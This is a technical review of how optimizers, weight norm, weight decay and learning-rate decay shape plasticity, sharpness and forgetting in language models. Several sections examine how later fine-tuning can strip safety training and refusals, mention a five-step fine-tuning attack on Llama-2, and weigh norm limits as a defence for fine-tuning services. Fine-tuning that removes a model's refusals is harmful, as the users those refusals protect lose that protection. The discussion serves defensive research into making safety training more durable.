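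Embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, also stay with Adam, because a vector's length can carry information. *Survey of Optimizers* also notes that training updates the rows of an embedding table very unevenly. If the whole table had one fixed norm, growth in the vectors of common tokens would shrink those of rare ones at every rescaling. Developers differ on whether to constrain the output layer, which turns the final signal into token predictions.

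### What the benchmarks found

Wen and colleagues tested Hyperball wrapped around Adam (AdamH) and around Muon (MuonH), a newer optimizer designed for matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. Muon averages recent gradients and then sets all the singular values of the result to about one, so that the update acts equally strongly in every direction. In earlier experiments, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank from roughly 30% to 10% as models and datasets grew.

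The main experiment trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter). The researchers fitted a curve to AdamW's results to estimate how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match each other optimizer's final loss. By this measure, Muon with weight decay had a speedup of about 10% and MuonH had one of 20–30%. MuonH's lead grew with longer training.

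Other comparisons are less clear. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with MuonH on 159 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW model. But the researchers chose both sets of hyperparameters by hand, and the two runs differed in their inner optimizer as well as in norm control. A public benchmark that fixes the model and data allows a cleaner comparison. AdamH reached the target loss in 4,875 steps, against 5,625 for AdamW. MuonH and a tuned version of Muon with weight decay both took 3,325 steps, and MuonH's loss was only 0.0008 lower. Fixing the norm may therefore gain very little over well-tuned weight decay.

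Hyperball also makes the learning rate easier to choose. Wen and colleagues varied the depth from 4 to 512 layers in one set of runs and the width from 128 to 2,048 in another, with 10 billion tokens per run. The best learning rate for AdamH and MuonH changed by a factor of about 1.4, which is one step in the sweep, since neighbouring learning rates differed by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. For the versions with weight decay, it changed by a factor of 2 to 4.

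*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* disputes the result for depth. In a deep network the small changes in all the layers add up, and by the paper's analysis the learning rate should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of layers, which would mean an elevenfold drop between 4 and 512 layers. The proof covers the worst case, in which every layer's change pushes the output in the same direction, so the effect in real networks may be much smaller. The paper also found that the best learning rate falls by about half for each tenfold increase in training tokens. With the paper's corrections for depth and data, MuonH was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a strong Muon baseline at the largest budget tested.

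### Why fixing the norm helps

MuonH usually starts behind Muon with weight decay and overtakes it late in training, apparently because of how their angular step sizes change. Under ordinary Muon, the weight norm grows from its initial value, so the angular step shrinks faster than the learning rate. MuonH fixes the norm, which keeps the angular step larger for longer. Larger steps make the loss noisier at first, but they also make more progress, which becomes visible in the loss once the learning rate falls and the noise decreases.

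Several groups tested this by giving ordinary Muon the angular steps of a MuonH run. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) did so with a 170-million-parameter model. Ordinary Muon finished with a loss of 3.073 and MuonH with 3.029. When they adjusted Muon's learning rate at every step to match MuonH's angular steps, Muon reached 3.030 without any constraint on the norm.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, proved that the two methods are exactly equivalent for scale-invariant weights if the starting point, angular steps and update directions match. They reproduced each optimizer's loss curve with the other, even in a network that was not exactly scale-invariant. Xiao and colleagues also converted the curves in both directions. They warn that the schedule still needs tuning when the norm is constant. When they made the learning rate fall more aggressively, MuonH improved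 faster early on but did worse later.

The most precise measurements come from Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They matched runs by the ratio of learning rate to weight norm, even though the learning rate and weight norm themselves changed very differently during training. In all 26 comparisons, with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the average gap between the loss curves was below 0.005. Changing only the random seed in one of these setups produced a gap of more than 0.01. The gap between a MuonH run and a matched run with weight decay was 0.0012 after a brief initial disturbance.

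Scale invariance alone does not explain this agreement. Liu and colleagues froze the gains in a model without query and key normalization, which made it closer to scale-invariant, yet the average gap rose from 0.005 to 0.018. They have no explanation for the increase.

So a constant norm has no special value in itself. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues let the norm grow faster late in training, which shrank the angular steps, and the final loss was lower than with ordinary weight decay. According to the geometric explanation, the weights of such a model should also change direction less during fine-tuning at a given learning rate. But Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions to the loss, and two models with the same loss curve may still differ in what they have learned and how they behave afterwards.

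### Other quantities to hold fixed

Some methods control the largest singular value, the most that a matrix can stretch any input. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) describes two of them. Before every update, MuonSphere rescales each matrix so that its largest singular value equals a set target. The Spectral Sphere Optimizer also accounts for that constraint when choosing the update, which turns the matrix further for the same step size. Muon++, from *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026), avoids the rescaling by leaving the direction of greatest stretch unchanged, so the largest singular value stays the same if the step is small enough.

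Muon with ordinary weight decay also limits the largest singular value, though only from above. Write $\|W\|_{\text{op}}$ for the largest singular value of $W$. Muon's update has a largest singular value of one, so

$$\|W_{t+1}\|_{\text{op}} \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,\|W_t\|_{\text{op}} + \eta$$

At $\|W_t\|_{\text{op}} = 1/\lambda$, weight decay reduces the norm by $\eta$ per step, the most that the update can add. A matrix below this limit therefore cannot cross it, and one above it shrinks towards it. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Muon with weight decay converges to a solution of the training problem with this bound as a constraint.

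The bound constrains the weight norm only loosely. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound is 10, and a 4096 by 4096 matrix whose singular values all reached 10 would have a norm of 640. Even with the largest singular value fixed, the norm of such a matrix can vary by a factor of up to 64, depending on the other singular values. In practice Muon tends to keep the singular values fairly even, which makes the two kinds of constraint behave more alike. Wen and colleagues chose the matrix norm partly because it takes much less computation.

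Finer constraints apply to single rows or columns. In nGPT, a transformer design from 2024, every column has length one. *Muown* (2026) controls the length of each row during training with Muon. Freezing the row lengths at their initial values beat plain Muon at the smaller learning rates and prevented a training run from diverging at a rate of 0.004. Updating the lengths with a separate optimizer improved the results further.

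| Method | What it holds fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperball (AdamH, MuonH) | Norm of the whole matrix | How the norm is divided among rows, columns and singular values |
| Spectral Sphere Optimizer, MuonSphere, Muon++ | Largest singular value | The other singular values, and with them the norm |
| Muon with weight decay | Nothing, but the largest singular value cannot stay above 1/λ | The norm, up to a high ceiling |
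| nGPT, Muown with frozen rows | Length of every column or row | Only the directions of the columns or rows |

Fixing the norm of every row or column also fixes the norm of the matrix, but the reverse is not true. Under Hyperball, some rows can grow while others shrink, and an update of a given size then turns the shorter rows further than the longer ones. Fixing the matrix norm therefore controls only how far the matrix as a whole turns.

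### What norm control could do for safety

The clearest benefit is to research. Two models of the same shape that start with the same $R$ end pretraining with the same norm, even if their schedules differ. If one of them then stops refusing sooner in an identical fine-tuning run, the norm of the constrained matrices cannot be the reason.

Fixing the norm also lets the developer choose the final angular step. Yuan and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak under both MuonH and Muon. The angular step also fell to a tenth of its peak under MuonH, but under Muon it fell to 4.7% on average, because the weights had grown in the meantime. This control is useful for comparing pretraining runs, but it does not protect the finished model, because only the norm carries over into fine-tuning, not the angular step.

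The usual choice of $R$ may even make fine-tuning more disruptive. Wen and colleagues draw the initial weights so that a 4096 by 4096 matrix has a norm of about 64. In the earlier worked example, AdamW with the default weight decay gave a matrix of that size a norm of about 159. If both were fine-tuned with AdamW at the same learning rate, the Hyperball matrix would turn about 2.5 times as far. Over the example's 100 steps, it would turn between 0.37 and 3.7 degrees, depending on how consistent the gradients are.

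A developer could choose a larger $R$ without changing the angular steps in pretraining, and the gains could absorb the extra scale. But Hyperball is a training rule, and nothing in the released weights enforces it. Anyone with those weights can fine-tune them with AdamW and offset the larger norm with a higher learning rate.

### Keeping the constraint during fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for customers could keep the weight norm fixed during fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues showed that such training works, though their reasons for using it were unrelated to safety. They pretrained Puro-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with MuonH, then used MuonH again for supervised fine-tuning.

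Because the learning rate is also the angular step, their settings show roughly how far the matrices turned with each step. The steps began at about 2.9 degrees and fell to 0.6 degrees by the end of the first phase of pretraining and 0.023 degrees by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning started at 0.006 degrees per step, about a quarter of the last pretraining value.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained versions of the model in the same way, on mathematics, on mathematics and code, and on a broad mixture of instructions. The version that had seen its best data last, and whose final weights were an average of six checkpoints, kept its lead after fine-tuning, scoring higher on grade-school mathematics and, after the broad mixture, on general ability and following instructions. The two versions had nearly the same matrix norms, so the norm is an unlikely explanation. Their final angular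 steps differed, but so did their data order and averaging, so the result doesn't show that step size caused the lead. They did not test refusals or measure how much earlier behaviour the models lost.

For a fine-tuning service, the constraint would offer a firm limit on the total turn. No step can turn a constrained matrix by much more than $\eta_t$ radians, so the whole run cannot turn it by much more than the sum of the learning rates. (LoRA would need a different rule. One of its two thin matrices normally starts at zero, so it has no initial norm to preserve.)

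It is hard to set a limit that blocks attacks without also blocking ordinary fine-tuning. With Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning schedule, a run of 1,000 steps could turn each matrix by up to 2.9 degrees. A limit low enough to rule out the five-step attack on Llama-2, about 0.4 degrees by the earlier estimate, would allow only about 70 steps at the starting rate of the Puro-2B fine-tuning, and ordinary customers would often need more.

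Muon's updates might also help in a way that the angle doesn't measure, because they cannot line up entirely with a single input. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, Muon spreads each update evenly over 4,096 directions. A step that turns the matrix by $\eta$ radians then changes the output for any single input by at most about $\eta$ times the output's typical size. An update of the same size concentrated in one direction could change the output 64 times as much. A handful of similar harmful examples might therefore do less damage per degree of rotation under MuonH than under AdamW. The changes would still add up over many steps and layers, and an attacker could train for longer. To test this directly, one could fine-tune copies of one safety-trained model with each optimizer on the same data, stop when the matrices had turned equally far, and compare the refusals.

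## Pretraining weight decay and later fine-tuning

Han and colleagues found that models pretrained with more weight decay learn more from the same fine-tuning run, as we would expect if a smaller weight norm makes a model easier to change. But their experiments measured how well models learn new tasks, including safety training, and not how easily they lose what safety training taught them.

### How the study measured plasticity

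Plasticity is a trained model's ability to learn new tasks with further training. Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour. The two are not simply opposites, since a model can learn a new task well and keep its old skills, or fail at both.

Han and colleagues pretrained models of two designs, Llama-2 (0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (1.5 billion), an open design from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained four groups of models on 20 tokens per parameter and a fifth group, of OLMo-2 models, on 140. Within each group, only the weight decay coefficient differed. They tested ten values from 0 to 10 in the two smaller Llama groups, and between three and eleven values from 0 to 1.0 in the other groups.

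The researchers then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks and tested them on each one. Six tasks required written-out reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one was safety training. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.00001 for all but the largest model.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay for reasoning after fine-tuning |
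|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The usual default weight decay of 0.1 was never the best value for later learning. Some of the best values are imprecise because the 4-billion-parameter group included only three values (0, 0.1 and 1.0) and the OLMo-2 groups went no higher than 1.0. The best value for OLMo-2 at 20 tokens per parameter could therefore be above 1.0.

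Among the models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, pretraining loss rose with weight decay, from 2.609 at a decay of 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, yet both higher-decay models did noticeably better at reasoning after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, however, they scored lower on the five language and common-sense benchmarks, where the three models averaged 61%, 60% and 56% in order of increasing decay. Han and colleagues conclude that weight decay does not seem to affect this starting performance. That fits the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whose listed averages differ by at most one point, but not the five-point drop at 140.

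### The safety task

For safety training, Han and colleagues mixed 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety-related ones. They fine-tuned the pretrained models on each mixture and gave them 100 harmful prompts. A separate model rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 0 to 4. Han and colleagues plot these scores but don't tabulate them, and they count the task among those on which more weight decay than the default helped.

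This is weak evidence that a model pretrained with more weight decay responds better to safety training. The test used only a hundred prompts, the models were learning to follow instructions and to refuse at the same time, and a half-billion-parameter model might get a low harmfulness score by answering incoherently. The experiment also ended with safety training, so it did not test whether later fine-tuning would undo it.

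### Does the norm explain it?

The direction of the result fits the geometric explanation. Han and colleagues confirmed that the weights of their OLMo-2 models shrink as weight decay increases, except in the input embeddings, which they exempted from decay.

At 20 tokens per parameter, OLMo-2 trained for only about 14,300 steps, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ more than half of the initial gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value would remain at the end. If the weights started at a typical size of 0.02, the balance equation gives a final typical size of about 0.029 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.009 with $\lambda = 1.0$, a ratio of about 3.3. These are the author's estimates, not measurements. With these norms, and assuming random gradients, the longest fine-tuning job, three epochs on 395,000 mathematics problems, would turn the matrices by about 1.6 degrees in the $\lambda = 0.1$ model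 and about 5.3 degrees in the $\lambda = 1.0$ model.

Sweeping the learning rate should cancel the effect of a difference in weight norm. Han and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models pretrained with weight decay of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 on two reasoning datasets. For each model and dataset, they tried every combination of three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.00006), three batch sizes and three values of fine-tuning weight decay, for a total of 216 runs. Models pretrained with more decay still did better, both on average and at each model's best settings.

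This counts against a pure norm effect. The large-norm model ($\lambda = 0.1$) should turn about as far per step at a learning rate of 0.00003 as the small-norm model ($\lambda = 1.0$) does at 0.00001, so the higher rate could have offset the larger norm. But the sweep may have been too narrow to rule out a pure norm effect. If the small-norm model learns best at 0.00003 or above, the large-norm model would need a rate of about 0.0001, which was not tested. The sweep also left out the safety task.

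Han and colleagues themselves point to three other effects of weight decay:

- They trained simple linear classifiers to read the sentiment or topic of a text from the model's internal signals. The classifiers were generally more accurate when the model had had more decay, so the information was easier to separate.
- More decay simplified the attention layers. At $\lambda = 1.0$, the combined query-key matrices needed only about half as many singular values to account for 95% of the total.
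- The gap between loss on training text and loss on unseen text narrowed steadily as decay rose, a sign of less overfitting.

The first finding is the hardest to explain by the norm. The linear classifiers were applied to the model before fine-tuning, so the size of a fine-tuning step cannot affect their accuracy, which correlated strongly with how well the model later learned. Still, weight decay changed the norm and everything on this list together, and nobody varied one while holding the others fixed. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) call the three effects potential explanations in their own summary of the work, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*.

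The angular step during pretraining could also explain why weight decay helps later fine-tuning. Raising $\lambda$ tenfold roughly triples this step, and larger steps might lead to a different kind of solution. In a second sweep, Han and colleagues pretrained nine OLMo-2 models, combining three decay values with three learning rates, and found that more decay helped at every learning rate. Two of these models, one with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\eta = 0.0004$ and the other with $\lambda = 1.0$ and $\eta = 0.0002$, nearly separate the effect of the norm from that of the angular step. Their equilibrium angular steps differ by only about 10%, while their equilibrium norms differ by a factor of 1.8. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the second model, which has the smaller norm, should learn better if the norm matters, whereas the two should do about equally well if the pretraining steps matter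 instead. The paper does not make this comparison, though the runs for it exist.

### More direct tests of the norm

Switching weight decay off partway through pretraining gives a cleaner test, because both models are trained identically after that point. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) applied decay to a 1.4-billion-parameter model for only the first 44% of training. At that point, the model's weight norms were 12–16% of those in a run without decay, and its loss was 0.26 higher. Its loss fell below the other run's after 73% of training and finished 0.0275 lower.

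Arefin and colleagues tested whether the larger angular steps caused this advantage in a model of 162 million parameters. They held its norms fixed and replayed only the angular steps they had measured in runs with and without early decay. The replay reproduced the advantage (0.022, against 0.017 in the original runs), and most of it came from steps taken after the decay had ended. A smaller norm left over from earlier training can therefore improve later learning at the same learning rate, as the geometric explanation requires.

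Weight decay during pretraining does not always improve the final loss. Decay applied from 60% of the way through training shrank the weights by the same factor but made the final loss worse. With AdamW, early decay helped the 162-million-parameter model but not one with 405 million parameters. The later training in these experiments was also more pretraining on the same kind of text, at much higher learning rates than fine-tuning uses.

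Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches Between a Language Model and Its Embedding Table*, found a case in which part of an apparent loss of plasticity was due to a step that had become too small. They studied public checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose developers applied weight decay to the matrices but not to the input embeddings. Between steps 70,000 and 300,000, the matrices had 80–98% of the size that the equilibrium formula predicts, which is good evidence for the first link of the chain in a released model. Without decay, the typical entry in the embedding table grew from 0.020 to 0.153.

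Nakatsuka and Kubo then replaced the embedding table with a new one, reset the output layer to zeros, and trained both for 300 steps with all the layers in between frozen. At a fixed learning rate, later checkpoints relearned more slowly. When they scaled the learning rate to the size of the table and gave the new table the statistics of the old one, later checkpoints had the lower loss, by 0.08 to 0.12. The second correction is unrelated to step size and accounts for the frozen layers having adapted to the old kind of embeddings. In small networks they trained themselves, leaving the learning rate unscaled raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.23 without weight decay on the table and by less than 0.02 with it. Decaying the table raised the pretraining loss by 0.04 to 0.06.

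The norm is less convincing as a general explanation of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, always with a weight decay of 0.1. After each rotation they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it less efficiently, but the decline did not track the size of the model's weights. The 106-million-parameter model began to deteriorate at the eighth rotation, and its average weight then shrank until the twentieth. The 53-million-parameter model kept improving through the seventh rotation while its weights grew. An average over the whole network is a crude measure because it includes biases and gains, but a dominant norm effect should have shown up in it.

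The evidence suggests that the weight norm has a modest effect. It affects how much a model learns when the learning rate is fixed, and it probably explains only part of what Han and colleagues observed.

### Why plasticity cuts both ways for safety

A model that learns easily from safety training may also learn easily from later fine-tuning. Whether it then loses its refusals sooner depends on why it learns easily and on how its developer decides when to stop safety training.

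Suppose the norm is the whole explanation, and a small-norm model turns three times as far at every step as other models. If the developer gives all models the same number of safety-training steps, this model moves three times as far towards refusing, and a later fine-tuning run also moves it three times as far in some other direction. The two effects could roughly cancel. If the developer instead stops once the refusal rate reaches a target, the small-norm model reaches it in fewer steps, after turning about as far in total as the others. A customer's fine-tuning run at standard settings would then disturb it more than the others.

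If pretraining weight decay affects later fine-tuning by making internal representations clearer, it could make safety training either easier or harder to undo. The model might need only a small change to learn when to refuse, and an equally small change might reverse that training. Alternatively, a sharper separation between harmful and harmless requests might make refusals harder to remove.

Elasticity is the pull back towards the pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises it as a model first resisting safety training and later rebounding from it. If this is right, the models that are hardest to make safe should also revert fastest, whereas the worry about plasticity is that the easiest ones revert.

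No published study appears to have tested which is right by varying pretraining weight decay, giving the models the same safety training and then measuring how fast they lose it. The closest result is from Han and colleagues, who measured forgetting by comparing the models' accuracy on the five language and common-sense benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks. The more plastic models tended to finish with higher accuracy, but in some cases they had lost more of their initial accuracy. That trade-off would worry a safety team, but the analysis measured general ability, not refusals.

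The missing experiment would take fairly little compute, because Han and colleagues have already pretrained the models. It would bring models with different decay values to the same harmfulness score, then fine-tune them on harmless data and count refusals along the way. One comparison should use the same learning rate for every model, as a careless developer would. Another should compare models that have learned the new task equally well. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this second method to measure the loss of general abilities. If high-decay models lost more refusals in the first comparison but not in the second, the weight norm would be the likely cause.

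### Weight decay after pretraining

Weight decay can also be applied during safety training or fine-tuning, but few researchers have studied its effect there. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that changing weight decay during fine-tuning had a minimal and noisy effect on the loss. In the 216-run sweep by Han and colleagues, the benefit of pretraining decay persisted whether fine-tuning used a decay of 0, 0.1 or 1.0. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a comparison of defences against harmful fine-tuning, kept the coefficient at 0.1 in both safety training and fine-tuning, so it did not test the effect of other values.

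Fine-tuning is usually too short, and its learning rate too low, for decay to shrink the weights much. In the longest job by Han and colleagues, about 18,500 steps, a decay coefficient of 0.1 would shrink the original weights by about 0.9%, and a coefficient of 1.0 by about 9%. Decay can have a larger effect during safety training. For two of the defences in *Beyond Average Safety*, safety training lasts about 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, so a coefficient of 0.1 would remove about 39% of the trained weights' starting values. The same coefficient would remove 0.2% during the later fine-tuning, which lasts 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001.

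Weight decay has a different effect with adapters, because it shrinks the adapter and so pulls the model back towards its frozen weights. If those weights include the safety training, strong decay on a customer's adapter would keep the model closer to its safe starting point, but the model would learn less of the new task. Strong decay would slowly erase the safety training if it were stored in an adapter that the customer continues to train.

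Developers can also reduce a model's plasticity after pretraining by fine-tuning it for too long. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 epochs before reinforcement learning. The 32-epoch version had larger weights and assigned a probability close to 1 to every token it predicted. Reinforcement learning then changed its weights less and improved it less, even though its gradients were larger.

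Very long safety training would not necessarily make refusals equally hard to shift. Reinforcement learning rewards the better of a model's own answers, so it can do little with a model that always gives the same answer. Supervised fine-tuning does not need the model's answers to vary, because the training data supplies the answers.

### Choosing a value

For a small model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay between 0.5 and 1.0 is worth trying. Values in this range gave the lowest pretraining loss of those tested, and 1.0 gave the best reasoning after fine-tuning. At 140 tokens per parameter, 0.3 looks like a sensible compromise because it raised the pretraining loss by only 0.012.

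These numbers do not carry over to the models that developers release. The public 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saw about 4 trillion tokens, or some 2,700 per parameter. Han and colleagues suspect that the best weight decay may keep falling as training gets longer, and they accept that for very large or heavily trained models a lower pretraining loss may be worth more than plasticity. A developer at that scale would have to run its own small-scale sweep and judge each candidate value after fine-tuning. With little extra work, it could also test refusals after safety training and again after a round of harmless fine-tuning.

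The evidence so far doesn't justify choosing weight decay to make safety training last. Lower decay would slow the loss of safety training only when people fine-tune at the standard learning rate, and it might make the developer's own safety training less effective. A fine-tuning service can get the same protection by lowering the learning rate, without changing pretraining.

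## Learning-rate decay, sharpness and forgetting

The weight norm affects how far fine-tuning turns a model's weights, but the harm done by a given turn depends on sharpness, which the learning rate late in pretraining seems to influence. Developers usually lower that rate towards zero because this produces a better base model, but the model may then lose more of its abilities in fine-tuning.

### Why the learning rate limits sharpness

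Near a low point, the loss along any one direction looks like a parabola. If $h$ is its curvature and $x$ the distance from the bottom, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$ and the gradient is $hx$. One step of plain gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,x_t$$

As long as $\eta h$ is below 2, every step brings the weights closer to the bottom, even if they overshoot it. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$ in every direction.

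The Hessian is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss in every direction. Sharpness usually means its largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness tended to grow during training until it reached the stability limit of about $2/\eta$, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Training then continued with the sharpness hovering around the limit, rather than diverging as the parabola would suggest. They called this state the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate, sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new, higher limit.

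Those experiments used plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step. Language models train on small batches with Adam, so the result may not carry over. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, derived the corresponding limit for Adam with weight decay:

$$h_{\max} = \left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \lambda\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

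Here $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature after rescaling each weight by the typical size of its gradient, as Adam does. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the last factor is 19. Weight decay hardly matters in this formula because $\lambda$ is typically 0.1, while $2/\eta$ is about 6,700 at a learning rate of 0.0003. In small language models, the rescaled sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate decayed, as expected.

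Calculating the Hessian of a large model takes too much compute, so Kalra and colleagues also used a measure that needs less. They take the next update and scale it up until it raises the loss. The "critical sharpness" is two divided by the learning rate at which this happens. In the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, it dropped early and then rose for the rest of pretraining, while the learning rate fell towards a tenth of its peak. It kept rising in mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen data, in which the learning rate fell to zero. This fits the theory, but the learning rate was falling almost the whole time, so we can't tell from the checkpoints whether sharpness would have risen without the decay.

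### Forgetting as distance times curvature

Let $\theta$ be the pretrained weights, $\Delta$ the total change that fine-tuning makes to them, and $L$ the loss on pretraining text. For a small change,

$$L(\theta+\Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. After long pretraining the gradient is small, so Watts and colleagues drop the middle term. Forgetting, measured as the rise in pretraining loss, is then

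$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is the curvature along the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights. Moving twice as far in the same direction causes four times the forgetting, while doubling the curvature doubles it. Fine-tuning may not move the weights in the direction of greatest curvature, so $\kappa$ can be much smaller than the sharpness. A limit on sharpness therefore limits forgetting only loosely.

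Watts and colleagues checked the formula on models with 60 million parameters. The formula usually predicted more forgetting than they observed, so it works best as a rough upper bound. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates but much less accurate at high ones or after very long pretraining.

For scale-invariant weights, the formula can be rewritten in terms of angles. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* shows that doubling the norm of such weights divides every curvature by four, although the model's answers stay the same. The paper therefore defines "spherical sharpness" as the sharpness after rescaling the weights to a norm of one. If $\phi = \|\Delta\|/\|W\|$ is the angle of the turn and $\hat\kappa = \|W\|^2\kappa$ is the curvature at norm one, then

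$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi^2\,\hat\kappa$$

The weight norm now appears only in $\phi$, and $\hat\kappa$ measures how much damage a given rotation does. These are the second and third links of the geometric explanation.

Ordinary curvature depends on both a matrix's norm and how much damage a turn of a given angle does, so studies that measure it mix the two effects. In the earlier worked example, a slow decline in the learning rate reduced a matrix's norm from 159 to 95. This smaller norm would make the matrix's ordinary curvature 2.8 times as large even if a one-degree turn did no more damage than before.

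### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, tuning the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the model that had seen 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. It did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining".

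These checkpoints all came from one pretraining run, so the later ones had also reached a lower learning rate. To separate the effect of longer pretraining from that of a lower learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. The models with longer pretraining still lost more of their ability to predict general text, both from random noise of a fixed size and from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Even with the learning rate tuned for the new task, long enough pretraining left the fine-tuned model worse at general text on four of six fine-tuning datasets.

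The final learning rate was zero in every run, so it cannot explain this difference. Learning-rate decay could still explain it, because a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to rise.

Springer and colleagues offer another explanation that does not involve the learning-rate schedule. They analysed a simple linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Each new pattern improves the model less than the one before, but also gives fine-tuning more to disrupt. Eventually, the extra damage from fine-tuning exceeds the benefit of learning another pattern.

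The effect may not matter yet for larger models. Springer and colleagues did not find it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it appeared after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. If the effect depends on that ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would not show it until it had been trained on more than 17 trillion tokens.

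### What happens when the learning rate falls

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute overtraining to learning-rate decay. They estimated sharpness by adding tiny random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In five models with public checkpoints, this estimate rose during pretraining. For two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining, then decayed at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate started to fall.

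Forgetting followed the same pattern in SmolLM3. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints for 500 steps each and tested them on six benchmarks of general ability. The loss of accuracy jumped for checkpoints saved after the pretraining learning rate began to fall, and fine-tuning also changed the internal signals of those checkpoints more.

Another of their experiments suggests why sharpness would have this effect. They fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at a range of learning rates and compared them at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. The models fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more general ability. Within a single step, the internal signals changed in proportion to the step's length, but the improvement in the loss levelled off as the step got longer. Large steps therefore disturbed the model more for the same progress. Starting from a sharper checkpoint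 had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

The evidence that decay is the cause is weaker than these curves suggest. Developers often change the training data when they lower the learning rate, as the Allen Institute did in OLMo 2's mid-training, and new data could also make a model more fragile. To test the cause directly, Rofin and colleagues resumed SmolLM3's pretraining from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the last 1,000 steps. If decay were the cause, sharpness should have risen only in the second run, but the two curves were similar and, if anything, drifted slightly downwards. The researchers suspect that the run was too short, or that switching to a different text dataset disturbed it, and they acknowledge that they can't claim causation.

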